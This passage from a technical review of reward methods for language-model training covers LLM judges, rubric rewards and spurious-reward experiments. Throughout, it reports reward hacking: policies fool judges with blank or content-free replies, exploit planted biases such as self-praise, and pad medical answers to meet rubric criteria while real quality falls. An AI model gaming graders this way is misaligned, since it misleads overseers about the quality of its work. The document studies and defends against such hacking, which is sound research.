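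| Single answers | 8 answers | 40.1% | 5.3% | 12.4% |
| Pairs that share one answer | 7 pairs | 41.0% | 6.3% | 13.9% |
| All pairs | 28 pairs | 43.9% | 8.5% | 14.7% |
| Groups of three | 56 triples | 42.0% | 10.1% | 13.1% |

Scoring answers one at a time brought no gain on the hard prompts, while comparing all pairs improved every result. Comparing groups of three gave a further gain only on the hard prompts. The extra judgements take a lot of compute when the judge reasons at length. When Liu, Yu and colleagues rewarded each answer by its share of wins against the rest of its group, training took about six times as long as with single scores.

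### RLLM against preference models and answer checkers

The main test of RLLM used 3,000 mathematics problems whose answers a rule-based program cannot reliably check, for example because the same formula can be written in many ways. The table shows the average score on five mathematics competitions and the score on a set of physics problems. Some of the reward methods also used a reference answer.

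| Source of the reward | Sees the reference answer | Mathematics | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 35.2% | 15.6% |
| Preference model, Skywork 8B | No | 36.0% | 16.9% |
| Preference model for mathematics, AceMath 7B | No | 36.1% | 16.2% |
| Prompted judge, Qwen3-1.7B | No | 38.8% | 17.8% |
| Prompted judge, Qwen3-32B | No | 41.9% | 16.5% |
| Prompted judge, GPT-OSS-120B | No | 41.3% | 16.4% |
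| Trained judge, Qwen3-32B | No | 43.4% | 18.8% |
| Rule-based checker | Yes | 35.7% | 16.0% |
| Trained judge, Qwen3-32B | Yes | 43.2% | 19.4% |

The trained judge was much larger than the preference models, so size could explain part of its lead. But the prompted 1.7B judge was smaller than all of them and still did better, which suggests that reasoning before scoring helps. Reasoning alone isn't sufficient, since a prompted Llama-3.1-8B judge raised the mathematics score only to 35.7%. Each competition has only about 30 problems, so a gap of one or two points between the best judges could be due to chance.

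The comparison with the rule-based checker favours RLLM because the checker often can't recognise correct answers to these problems. When Aggarwal and colleagues instead trained on 3,000 problems with easily checked answers, the model trained with the checker scored 39.6%, and the one trained with the trained judge, without reference answers, scored 41.2%. The judge's lead fell from nearly eight points to under two, so its main advantage is making harder problems usable for training.

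Two further experiments show when training the judge helps. A 1.7B judge trained on its own solutions barely became more accurate, and the policy it trained scored 37.8%, slightly below the 38.8% reached with the untrained version. Training the 32B judge improved the policy only when the judge's training solutions came from that policy. Policies trained with judges that had learned from Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen3-8B solutions scored 41.1% and 40.4%, compared with 41.9% for the untrained judge. All three trained 32B judges had become more accurate on solutions like those in their own training data.

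### Judges trained to imitate a gold-standard judge

Open-ended requests have no answer key to show whether a policy has really improved, so Liu, Yu and colleagues treated the scores of GPT-OSS-120B, their "gold-standard" judge, as correct by definition. They used about 164,000 of its scores to train smaller Qwen3 judges, trained policies against those judges, and had the gold judge score the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

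Non-reasoning judges learned to output only the score. Most of the reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its score, then went through reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning mainly fixed formatting, reducing malformed outputs from between 5% and 10% to less than 1%.

The researchers trained three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps. With non-reasoning judges, most policies eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while their scores from the gold judge fell. Increasing the judge's size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters delayed the decline and generally raised the peak, but neither a larger judge nor a KL penalty prevented the decline. With reasoning judges that had imitated the gold judge's reasoning at length, the gold judge's scores kept rising.

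The next table reports agreement with the gold judge as Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with the gold judge | Policies' later scores from the gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fall |
| 14B, no reasoning, given criteria for each prompt | 89.7 | Fall |
| 4B, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning alone | 85.1 | Fall |
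| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning alone | 86.0 | Fall |
| 4B, imitated the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Keep rising |
| 8B, imitated the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Keep rising |

The two kinds of reasoning judge performed differently because only one had access to the gold judge's reasoning. The amount of reasoning also mattered. The 8B judge in the last row wrote an average of 982 tokens before scoring. A version that wrote about 200 tokens had an agreement of 86.0 and produced weaker policies, and one that wrote 43 had an agreement of 79.9 and led to more severe reward hacking. Among judges that compared pairs, reasoning and non-reasoning versions differed in the same way.

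Long training against reasoning judges also produced policies that scored well by misleading judges, including judges stronger than the policy. The gold judge's rising scores therefore don't prove that the answers improved. A small judge that imitates the gold judge's reasoning may also inherit its mistakes, so a policy that exploits those mistakes would score well with both. This could explain part of the benefit of access to the gold judge's reasoning, and a test scored by the gold judge cannot rule it out.

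### Accurate on a test set, harmful in training

The 14B judge without reasoning agreed with the gold judge slightly more often than the 4B reasoning judge did, but the gold judge's scores fell only for policies trained against the 14B judge. Accuracy on a fixed test set therefore does not show that a judge is safe to train against.

Aggarwal and colleagues found a more extreme case when they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on problems with complicated answers. The reward came from a checker that decided whether the policy's answer was equivalent to the reference. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with human labels on 95.2% of a set of test cases, and training with it raised the policy's average over several benchmarks from 13.3% to 31.8%. A 1.5B model called General-Verifier agreed with people on 82.7%, but training with it lowered the average to 9.5%. Even a rule-based program that was right on only 6% of the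 test cases did better, at 16.3%. (All 168 cases were ones on which this program and the model o3 disagreed, so 6% is far below its usual accuracy.)

The kind of error a checker makes may explain this. Rejecting a correct answer withholds a reward, while accepting a wrong one teaches the policy to repeat it. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that General-Verifier accepted a blank reply as correct on 66.8% of problems in one mathematics collection. The same checker caused no such damage in the RLLM experiments, where it raised Qwen3-1.7B's score from 35.2% to 37.7%. Whether a judge's weakness does harm also depends on the policy and the problems.

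Test accuracy is still somewhat informative. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 policies on school mathematics with judges that answered "yes" or "no" without reasoning or a reference answer. The table shows results for the 0.5B policy with three of the judges.

| Judge | Answers accepted, before → after 150 steps | Answers correct, before → after 150 steps |
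|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |

Across 12 combinations of policy and judge, the judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training accepted fewer wrong answers by the end (rank correlation −0.69). Yet even the 7B judge was accepting about half of the wrong answers by then, and no combination raised average accuracy by more than four points. The 1.5B policy gained 5.4 points when the reward came from an answer key, so its lack of progress was at least partly due to the judges. The 0.5B policy did not clearly improve even with the key. The runs were short and used small policies and untrained judges, which may be why the results look so much worse than RLLM's.

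### Training judges on known false positives

Zhao and colleagues began their work after a training run collapsed. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and contained no solution, but the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept marking them correct even though it had the reference answer. They then tested many judges on ten replies without any content. On one multi-subject question set, the 72B judge accepted these replies 51.4% of the time on average and GPT-4o accepted 10.4%, while OpenAI's o1 and Claude 4 accepted fewer than 1%.

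Neither prompting judges to think step by step nor taking a majority vote among several judgements reliably prevented them from being fooled, and both sometimes made them easier to fool. Larger judges were often easier to fool than medium-sized ones. Removing the question from the judge's prompt made judges much harder to fool.

Zhao and colleagues addressed this problem by training judges on examples of replies to reject. They added 20,000 new examples to 160,000 labelled judgements. For each new example, they had GPT-4o-mini write a solution, kept only the first sentence, and labelled it incorrect, since a first sentence usually announces a plan without solving anything. None of the ten test replies appeared in this data, yet a 7B judge trained on all 180,000 examples almost never accepted them. On a set of general reasoning questions, it accepted a blank reply 0.1% of the time, compared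 with 11.5% for a judge of the same size trained without the new examples. It also remained accurate on ordinary answers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.90 against human verdicts, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

This is good evidence that the judge learned to recognise replies without content rather than memorising a list. It doesn't address the errors Wang observed, where the accepted answers were fluent solutions of normal length with a mistake, such as a wrong final sum. A judge can catch those mistakes only by checking the work.

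Another defence changes the training procedure instead of the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) has two players argue before a judge. With an ordinary judge, the policy's reward kept rising while its accuracy in mathematics declined, but with debate its accuracy stayed at its peak.

### Screening a judge before training

A list of replies that fool a judge doesn't show which of them a policy will learn, because a policy can be rewarded only for something it actually writes. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine both conditions in a measure called exposure:

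$$\text{exposure}=N\times\hat p\times\text{FPR}$$

A given kind of empty reply earns an average of $N \times \hat p \times \text{FPR}$ rewards per training step, where $N$ is the number of answers in the step, $\hat p$ is how often the starting policy writes that kind of reply, and FPR, the false-positive rate, is how often the judge accepts it. With 256 answers per step, a reply that the policy writes 2% of the time and the judge accepts 61% of the time earns about 3.1 rewards per step. One that the policy writes 1% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of the time earns about 2.3. The policy should therefore exploit the first reply sooner, even though the judge accepts the second at a higher rate.

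The researchers recorded each exposure before training, then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO in 36 main runs against seven judges. The policy learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the runs. For the 24 runs with the four main judges, the last column of the table shows how well each score separated the patterns that a policy exploited from those it didn't. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Measured before training | First exploited pattern named correctly | Separation of exploited patterns |
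|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| Judge's false-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Policy's rate alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Judge's test accuracy | – | 0.379 |

Test accuracy was a worse predictor than guessing because some of the more accurate judges were easier to exploit. One judge with 97.9% accuracy was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, while the model it was built from had 93.3% accuracy and was exploited in one of three.

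No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 rewarded replies per step was exploited in the main runs. This threshold correctly predicted whether exploitation would occur in eight of nine runs with three judges that were not used to set it. In four further runs, a program rejected one pattern outright, and exposure correctly predicted which pattern would be exploited next in three of them. Exposure also predicted correctly in all six runs designed so that its prediction differed from that of one of its two factors.

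The policy exploited the vulnerable judges only on hard problems. Early in training, these judges accepted about a fifth of the answers to hard problems, so a rewarded empty reply scored well above its group's average and GRPO gave it an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems, where most answers already earned the reward, the advantage was only 0.7 to 0.8.

The conditions were artificial in that the researchers planted such replies in the policy's fine-tuning data. The original policy wrote them only 19 times in 174,760 answers, too rarely for training to pick them up. The planted replies made up about a quarter of the examples in most of the main runs and 3% to 3.8% in the six designed runs. Three control runs without planted replies showed no exploitation in 300 steps. Exposure also predicts only the first pattern. In several runs, another pattern that the judge accepted more often took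 over later.

This kind of screening needs a list of patterns to look for, and Lyu and colleagues used 14 known ones. A fluent wrong solution matches none of them. Wang tried to use measurements taken before training to predict how badly such solutions would fool three new judges, but the result was inconclusive.

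## Rubrics graded by a language model

Even a judge model that reasons well needs criteria for grading. A rubric lists the criteria for one prompt, and a language model marks each as met or not. A mathematics problem has a final answer to check, but medical advice can include the right diagnosis and the wrong dose. A rubric can grade these separately, while a single score from 1 to 10 combines them.

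### Writing criteria and adding up the marks

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used rubrics to compute rewards for reinforcement learning on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. For each prompt, a language model read the question and a reference answer and wrote a rubric averaging 7.5 criteria. Each criterion had to make sense on its own, so that a judge without specialist knowledge could check it. The model also labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, meaning an error to avoid.

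A second model, GPT-4o-mini, then judges the policy's answer. Write $c_j$ for its verdict on criterion $j$, which is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if not, and $w_j$ for the criterion's weight. The reward is

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Dividing by the total weight makes rewards comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics. If the only criterion is that the final answer matches a key, the formula becomes an ordinary verifiable reward.

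One of the medical prompts is a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq) for a full correction, but correcting the acidity that fast is risky, so the reference answer is to start with about 150 mEq. The table shows four of the seven criteria, with the weights the researchers assigned to each label.

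| Criterion | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | Essential | 1.0 |
| Explains that the first correction is only partial, to avoid overcorrection | Important | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | Important | 0.7 |
| Mentions that the base deficit indicates severe acidosis | Optional | 0.3 |

An answer that recommends 150 mEq and explains why, but does nothing else on the list, earns 1.7 of the 2.7 available points, for a reward of 0.63.

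Gunjal and colleagues also tried a version without the sum. The judge reads the whole rubric with the answer and gives one rating from 1 to 10, so it has to weigh the criteria itself.

### Gains over a single overall score

The baseline was the same judge giving a rating from 1 to 10 without a rubric. The version with a rubric and a single rating gave Qwen2.5-7B relative gains over this baseline of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and up to 7% on the science questions in GPQA-Diamond. The weighted sum did less well overall.

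A smaller experiment separates the effect of the rubric from the effect of the reference answer. It used 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 others for testing.

| Judge's rating | No reference answer | With a reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Without a rubric | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| With a rubric | 32.0% | 35.9% |

In the top row, the judge compares the policy's answer with the reference, while in the bottom row, only the model that writes the rubric is given the reference. Either aid alone adds about eight points, and the two together add twelve. Rubrics written by physicians gave 34.8%, so the model-written ones were about as useful.

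The weights had little effect. Removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls left it unchanged. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. Using one fixed list of generic criteria for every prompt also did worse than using rubrics written for each prompt.

GPT-4o-mini both provided the reward and graded the main HealthBench results, so some of the HealthBench gain may come from answers it wrongly credits. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is more reliable because that benchmark has an answer key.

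Scale AI, where Gunjal and colleagues did this work, also reports using rubric rewards to train a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, for legal analysis. The company says the trained model became more accurate than GPT-4.1, a much larger model that was not trained for the task.

### What a weak judge gives credit for

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, May 2026), by another group at Scale AI, tested how well such gains hold up. The group trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science prompts with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers against the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in training.

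Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the weighted share that all three panel members rejected. They also checked the medical runs on HealthBench, using GPT-4.1 as the grader. The untrained model scored 21.4% on HealthBench.

| Training judge | Agreement with the panel, medical / science | New credits the panel rejects, medical | New credits the panel rejects, science | HealthBench, peak → end |
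|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% / 76% | 39% → 65% | 63% → 75% | 29.3% → 27.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% / 92% | 15–21% throughout | 19–28% throughout | 31.9% → 31.6% |

Some of the early improvement with GPT-4o-mini as the grader was real. On medical prompts, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 over the first 250 steps, then slipped to 0.36 while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising. By the end, according to the panel's grading, the answers did not meet about two thirds of the criteria for which the policy was newly getting credit. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same increase of about 25 points in credits that the panel rejected.

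The panel's grades are also imperfect. On a score where 100 means perfect agreement with medical and science experts, its members scored 79 to 81, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80, and GPT-4o-mini scored 75 to 76. This gap of about five points on a fixed set of answers accompanied very different behaviour in training.

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe why the training judge had been wrong in each of 53,447 cases, and sorted the descriptions into groups. The bicarbonate criterion about partial correction can illustrate all of them:

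- In 36% of cases, the judge gave credit for a half-met criterion. An answer might recommend a partial correction without giving the reason.
- In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer only implied. "Dose with care" might pass as a recommendation to correct only part of the deficit.
- In 29%, it accepted loosely related content, such as a general paragraph on bicarbonate infusions.

The judging prompt included an instruction to reject any answer that met only part of a criterion. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same for both models. During training, the policy triggered more errors of the same kinds, and the proportions barely changed.

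Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so the researchers looked for a cheaper way to tell when to stop training. They put the rubric into the policy's own prompt, sampled answers, and measured how much less likely the policy was to write those answers without the rubric. A shrinking difference means the policy has learned to answer as if it could see the criteria. This measure followed the panel's score closely in all four runs (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of it. With GPT-4o-mini, the training judge's score was highest at or near the end, so it could not be used to tell when to stop.

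### Planting a known bias

With an ordinary judge, nobody knows in advance which errors a policy could exploit. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a testbed called CHERRL that adds a known one. One judge scores the answer against the rubric, a second judge looks for a particular feature, and the policy receives

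$$J_{\text{biased}}=J_{\text{clean}}+0.5\,b$$

where $b$ is 1 if the feature is present. Because the two parts stay separate, the researchers can see when the policy starts to pursue the bonus at the expense of the rubric.

They tested four planted preferences (for certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a fixed format) on two sets of prompts, and Qwen3-4B exploited the preference in six of the eight combinations. The table covers the HealthBench prompts, on which Qwen3-4B scored 42.8 before fine-tuning.

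| Planted preference | Step at which hacking began | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4 |
| Phrases of blessing | 68 | 43.2 |
| Certain words | 91 | 44.4 |
| Self-praise | 460 | 36.1 |

The most damaging preference took the longest to appear, so a 400-step run would have looked safe. Wang and colleagues attribute the timing to how common each feature was in good answers compared with poor ones during the first 60 steps. Phrases of blessing were about equally common in both, so training on the rubric did not suppress them. Self-praise was more common in poor answers (an odds ratio of roughly 0.57), and the policy took longer to learn that it raised the reward.

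The policy never exploited the format preference on HealthBench, perhaps because it rarely wrote in that format already. This fits the finding that a policy first exploits patterns that it already writes and that the judge accepts. CHERRL can test methods for detecting hacking, though it doesn't prevent hacking. An agent that compared early and late answers in the training logs, without seeing the two scores separately, located the start of hacking to within 10 steps in four of the six runs and was off by 16 and 82 steps in the other two. Simple monitors that judged each step in isolation missed the hacking in three runs.

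### What the rubric leaves out

Even a judge that makes no mistakes can only apply the criteria in the rubric. An answer that meets all four bicarbonate criteria scores 1, even if it also makes three false statements about kidney disease, because no criterion covers those statements. A stronger judge is less likely to give credit for criteria an answer doesn't meet, but it can't penalize errors that the rubric doesn't cover.

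Mahmoud and colleagues found this second problem in the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge. When the panel of three models could see the rubric, it preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%.

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
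| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Answers had grown from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. The instructions for these ratings probably increased the difference, since they required the panel to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. That is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but the training reward did not include it.

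The rubrics explain much of the change. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something made up 90.2% of the total weight, and criteria that require accuracy or forbid something made up 8.6%. Listing the facts a good answer should mention is easier than listing every way it could mislead. During training, the policy went from meeting 27.6% of the first group to meeting 42.5%, while its score on the second fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

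The policy also has to answer without seeing the rubric. When the researchers gave the untrained model the medical criteria, its answers scored 0.75 with the panel, about twice the best score that the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini reached without them. The untrained model could already meet most of the criteria. A policy that can't see the criteria can raise its score by writing longer answers that cover more points. The online factuality reward had a similar weakness until Chen and colleagues added a term for relevance.

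Using the stronger judge did reduce the damage. Overall quality fell by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 on medical prompts, and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 on science prompts. Each figure comes from a single training run.

### Buying back the decisive step

Adding up the points can reward the wrong answer even when the rubric is complete and the judge makes no mistakes. For example, a reply to the bicarbonate question might quote the patient's weight and blood values, call the acidosis severe, and explain that the first correction should be partial, but never tell the doctor what dose to give. It would earn 0.7 + 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.7 points, the same as the answer that gave the correct dose and the reason for it.

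*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) traces reward hacking to this kind of compensation. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage, the kind of score that training raises, is the HealthBench score on criteria written for each conversation. Appropriateness measures whether the answer gets the main decision right, using separate criteria that physicians had agreed on. With a weighted sum, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Most of the fall came early, with appropriateness on a set of 300 prompts dropping from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 steps.

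When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained policy replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. One criterion was that the reply should not bury the advice to see a doctor in text.

The incentive to name relevant items without discussing them was visible before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed, in points out of 100. Adding one more such mention raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, no more than a harmless paraphrase changed it.

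They then tested other explanations. Halving the maximum length made answers 42% shorter but left appropriateness at 27.1. New weights gave an appropriateness score of 25.3. A KL penalty strong enough to restore appropriateness also stopped the policy from learning. Changing how the marks were combined, while keeping the wording of every criterion, raised appropriateness. It rose to 34.9 when criteria had to be met in groups, and to 36.7 when the judge saw the whole rubric and gave a single rating.

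That last option produced the best results in *Rubrics as Rewards*. It recovers only about 40% of the loss, so summing is one of several causes, and missing criteria may well account for much of the rest. The effect also varies by subject. Appropriateness fell by 29 points in medicine, 11 in science and 7 in dialogue, but rose by 16 in creative writing.

### Grouping, omission and programmatic checks

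ProRubric, the remedy proposed in the same paper, has a language model sort each rubric into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical protocol. A group earns its combined weight only if the answer meets every criterion in it. If $p_i$ is the probability of meeting criterion $i$, and the criteria are independent, the value of improving on it is

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[r]}{\partial p_i}=\frac{W_k}{\sum_\ell W_\ell}\prod_{j\in I_k,\,j\neq i}p_j$$

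where $I_k$ is the group containing the criterion and $W_k$ is that group's weight. Suppose the dose and the reason for a partial correction form one group. If the policy gives the right dose 10% of the time, becoming 10 percentage points more likely to explain the reason adds only 0.006 to the expected reward, compared with 0.026 under the sum. If it gives the right dose 90% of the time, the same improvement adds 0.057.

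A gate can also protect the decisive step, by setting the whole reward to zero if the answer fails an essential criterion. The table compares the three calculations, with the patient's data and the severity of the acidosis as the second group.

| Answer | Weighted sum | Groups | Gate on the dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose and reason | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Everything except the dose | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0 |
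| Dose only | 0.37 | 0 | 0.37 |

Grouping and the gate both rank the first answer above the second. But grouping gives no credit for a correct dose without an explanation, which can leave the policy with little to learn from. When the researchers put all criteria into one group, about two thirds of the GRPO groups had identical rewards, so the policy learned nothing from them.

ProRubric also adds a failure clause to each group, such as "delays urgent care", that cancels the group's points regardless of what else the answer contains. The full method scored 36.8 on appropriateness and 35.0 on coverage. Both scores beat the weighted sum, but appropriateness is still far below the untrained model's 54.1 because the group scores are added together, so extra material can still raise the total. Supervised fine-tuning on answers released with the same dataset scored 66.3 on appropriateness and about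 equal to ProRubric on HealthBench, but its scores on medical and science exam questions fell, while ProRubric's did not.

Leaving out rubric criteria at random is meant to discourage shortcuts that work on every prompt. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves out a random share of each rubric at every training step. It grades all 16 answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria so that their scores stay comparable. A policy that opens every answer with a neat bulleted summary then gets credit for being "well-organized" only on steps that keep that criterion.

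They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade answers to other benchmarks. The table shows the scores Claude gave, and the late figures are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Training | Medical, peak | Medical, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About half the criteria omitted | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

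Omission mainly slows the decline. On science questions, stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have produced a much better model than training longer with omission, but finding that peak requires a second judge. Omission still helped when the researchers extended the runs to two passes through the data, though they ran each setting only once.

Rubrics often contain near-duplicate criteria, which make random removal less effective. If three criteria ask for the same thing and each has an independent 50% chance of removal, all three are removed together only 12.5% of the time. Removing them as a group raises this to 50% and further improved the results at every model size.

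Leaving out one of the four bicarbonate criteria at random does not fix the problem of a missing dose. The answer without a dose gets an average reward of 0.65, higher than the 0.62 for the answer with the dose and reason. When the dose criterion is the one left out, the incomplete answer gets full marks.

Programs can do some of the marking. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses them for questions about images, in a method called RLR³. For a criterion with a definite value, such as a time or a position in the picture, a language model only copies the value out of the policy's answer, and a program compares it with the target. The model doesn't see the target, so it can't fill in a value that the answer never stated. For the same reason, a judge marks the remaining criteria without seeing the image. RLR³ also has a gate that prevents extra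 detail from making up for a failed essential criterion.

Across three training sets, RLR³ raised Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B's average score on 15 benchmarks to between 77.7 and 78.2, compared with 76.4 to 77.4 when the reward checked only the final answer. These gains of one or two points combine the effects of the rubric, the programs and the gate. The researchers picked each run's best checkpoint by its score on the same benchmarks, which inflates the results for both methods. According to the abstract, the programs and the restricted view significantly reduced wrongly awarded credit in separate audits.

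In the bicarbonate rubric, a program could check whether the recommended dose is close to 150 mEq and whether the answer uses the right weight, but a judge would still have to assess whether the explanation for a partial correction makes sense.

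## Tests of whether a reward carries information

Training can raise a model's accuracy even when the reward doesn't distinguish good answers from bad ones, because it can also change the model in ways that have little to do with which answers were rewarded. One way to check for this is to train the same model with a reward that contains no information and see how much of the gain remains.

### A coin toss as the reward

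In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran this control on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a popular starting point for research on mathematical reasoning. They trained it with GRPO for 300 steps on the same problems in every run and changed only the rule for scoring an answer 1 or 0. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500.

| An answer earns 1 point if | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
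|---|---|
| it matches the answer key | 29.1 |
| it matches the most common of 64 answers sampled before training | 27.1 |
| it matches a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| it contains a boxed result, right or wrong | 13.8 |

Rewarding wrong answers still gives the model some guidance. The researchers took these answers from failed majority votes and suggest that many were close to the right value. Rewards assigned by coin toss give no guidance, yet they produced almost three quarters of the gain from rewards based on the answer key. Changing the chance of a reward to 70%, 30% or 0.1% led to similar gains at different speeds.

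Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on eight more models. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved clearly when only wrong answers earned points. The OLMo2 models improved significantly only when the rewards were based on the answer key, and spurious rewards left most Llama models unchanged or made them worse. TTRL, the method that trains on majority votes, improved every Qwen model but often failed to improve the others, although Zuo and colleagues had reported a gain for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

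The results also depend on the test. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 15.3 points when trained with the answer key and 10.2 with the coin toss. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the training data of every model in the study, the answer key did clearly better than the other rewards, which changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

### What changed in the model

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65.0% of its MATH-500 answers. It couldn't run the code, so it wrote the output itself. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and answers without it 28.0%. (One table in the paper gives 35.0% for answers without code, but only 28.0% fits the model's overall accuracy.) Training with coin-toss rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this shift alone would have raised the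 model's score to about 59.5%, accounting for roughly half of the observed gain.

The researchers also produced much of the gain without any training. When they made the model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose by 15.0 points, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost 21.6 points. In another run, they rewarded a boxed result only if the answer contained no Python, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B stopped improving. But the reward for wrong answers produced the same gain on MATH-500 with or without this restriction, so code can't be the whole explanation. Training may also have raised scores by reducing repetition, for example.

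### The dispute over the cause

A coin toss rewards right and wrong answers equally often, and GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so on average the training favours no answer. Shao and colleagues suspected that random rewards improved the model because of the clipping rule, which stops raising a token's probability once it has grown by a set fraction, typically 20%. Under this limit, a token with a probability of 0.80 can gain 0.16, but one with a probability of 0.05 can gain only 0.01. Random updates would then gradually favour whatever the model already tends to write. Without clipping, random rewards brought no reliable improvement in 650 steps, although some runs improved by chance. The first version of the paper left the mechanism open, and the revised version of February 2026 gives clipping as the explanation.

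Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, using the same model and nearly the same settings. Their runs often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. They also calculated that the training signal before clipping is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This is weaker evidence than the runs, because the larger signal is random and mostly cancels out over many steps, whereas even a small consistent bias adds up.

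Chen and colleagues also found a gain outside the Qwen family. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, went from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random rewards without clipping. The run became unstable and accuracy dropped sharply around step 150. A run with clipping produced a comparable gain. Chen and colleagues conclude that random rewards mainly help models that are already strong on the training problems. On harder problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy only fluctuated.

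To explain this, they calculate how much of the push towards correct answers a coin toss destroys. In a group of $G$ answers of which $n_c$ are correct, the expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta]=\frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{G}$$

With 16 answers, the loss is 4 if half of them are correct and 1.75 if 14 are, so a strong model loses less and its training fluctuates less. But the loss always equals the push that an answer key would have provided, so the coin toss gives an average push of zero however many answers are correct. The formula can explain why a strong model is harmed little, but not why it improves.

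Another proposed cause is that the models had seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports evidence that common benchmarks had leaked into Qwen2.5's pre-training data. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised, only accurate rewards steadily improved performance beyond the original model's limits. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) locates the parts of the network through which spurious rewards bring out memorised answers. However, it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which partly assumes the conclusion.

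Memorised answers don't explain everything Shao and colleagues observed. Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in benchmark problems, but it stopped writing code when they retold a problem as a different story. The model seems more likely to have memorised a way of solving familiar kinds of problem. The gain in the distilled Llama model doesn't settle the question, because Chen and colleagues describe both its base model and its teacher as contaminated with MATH-500.

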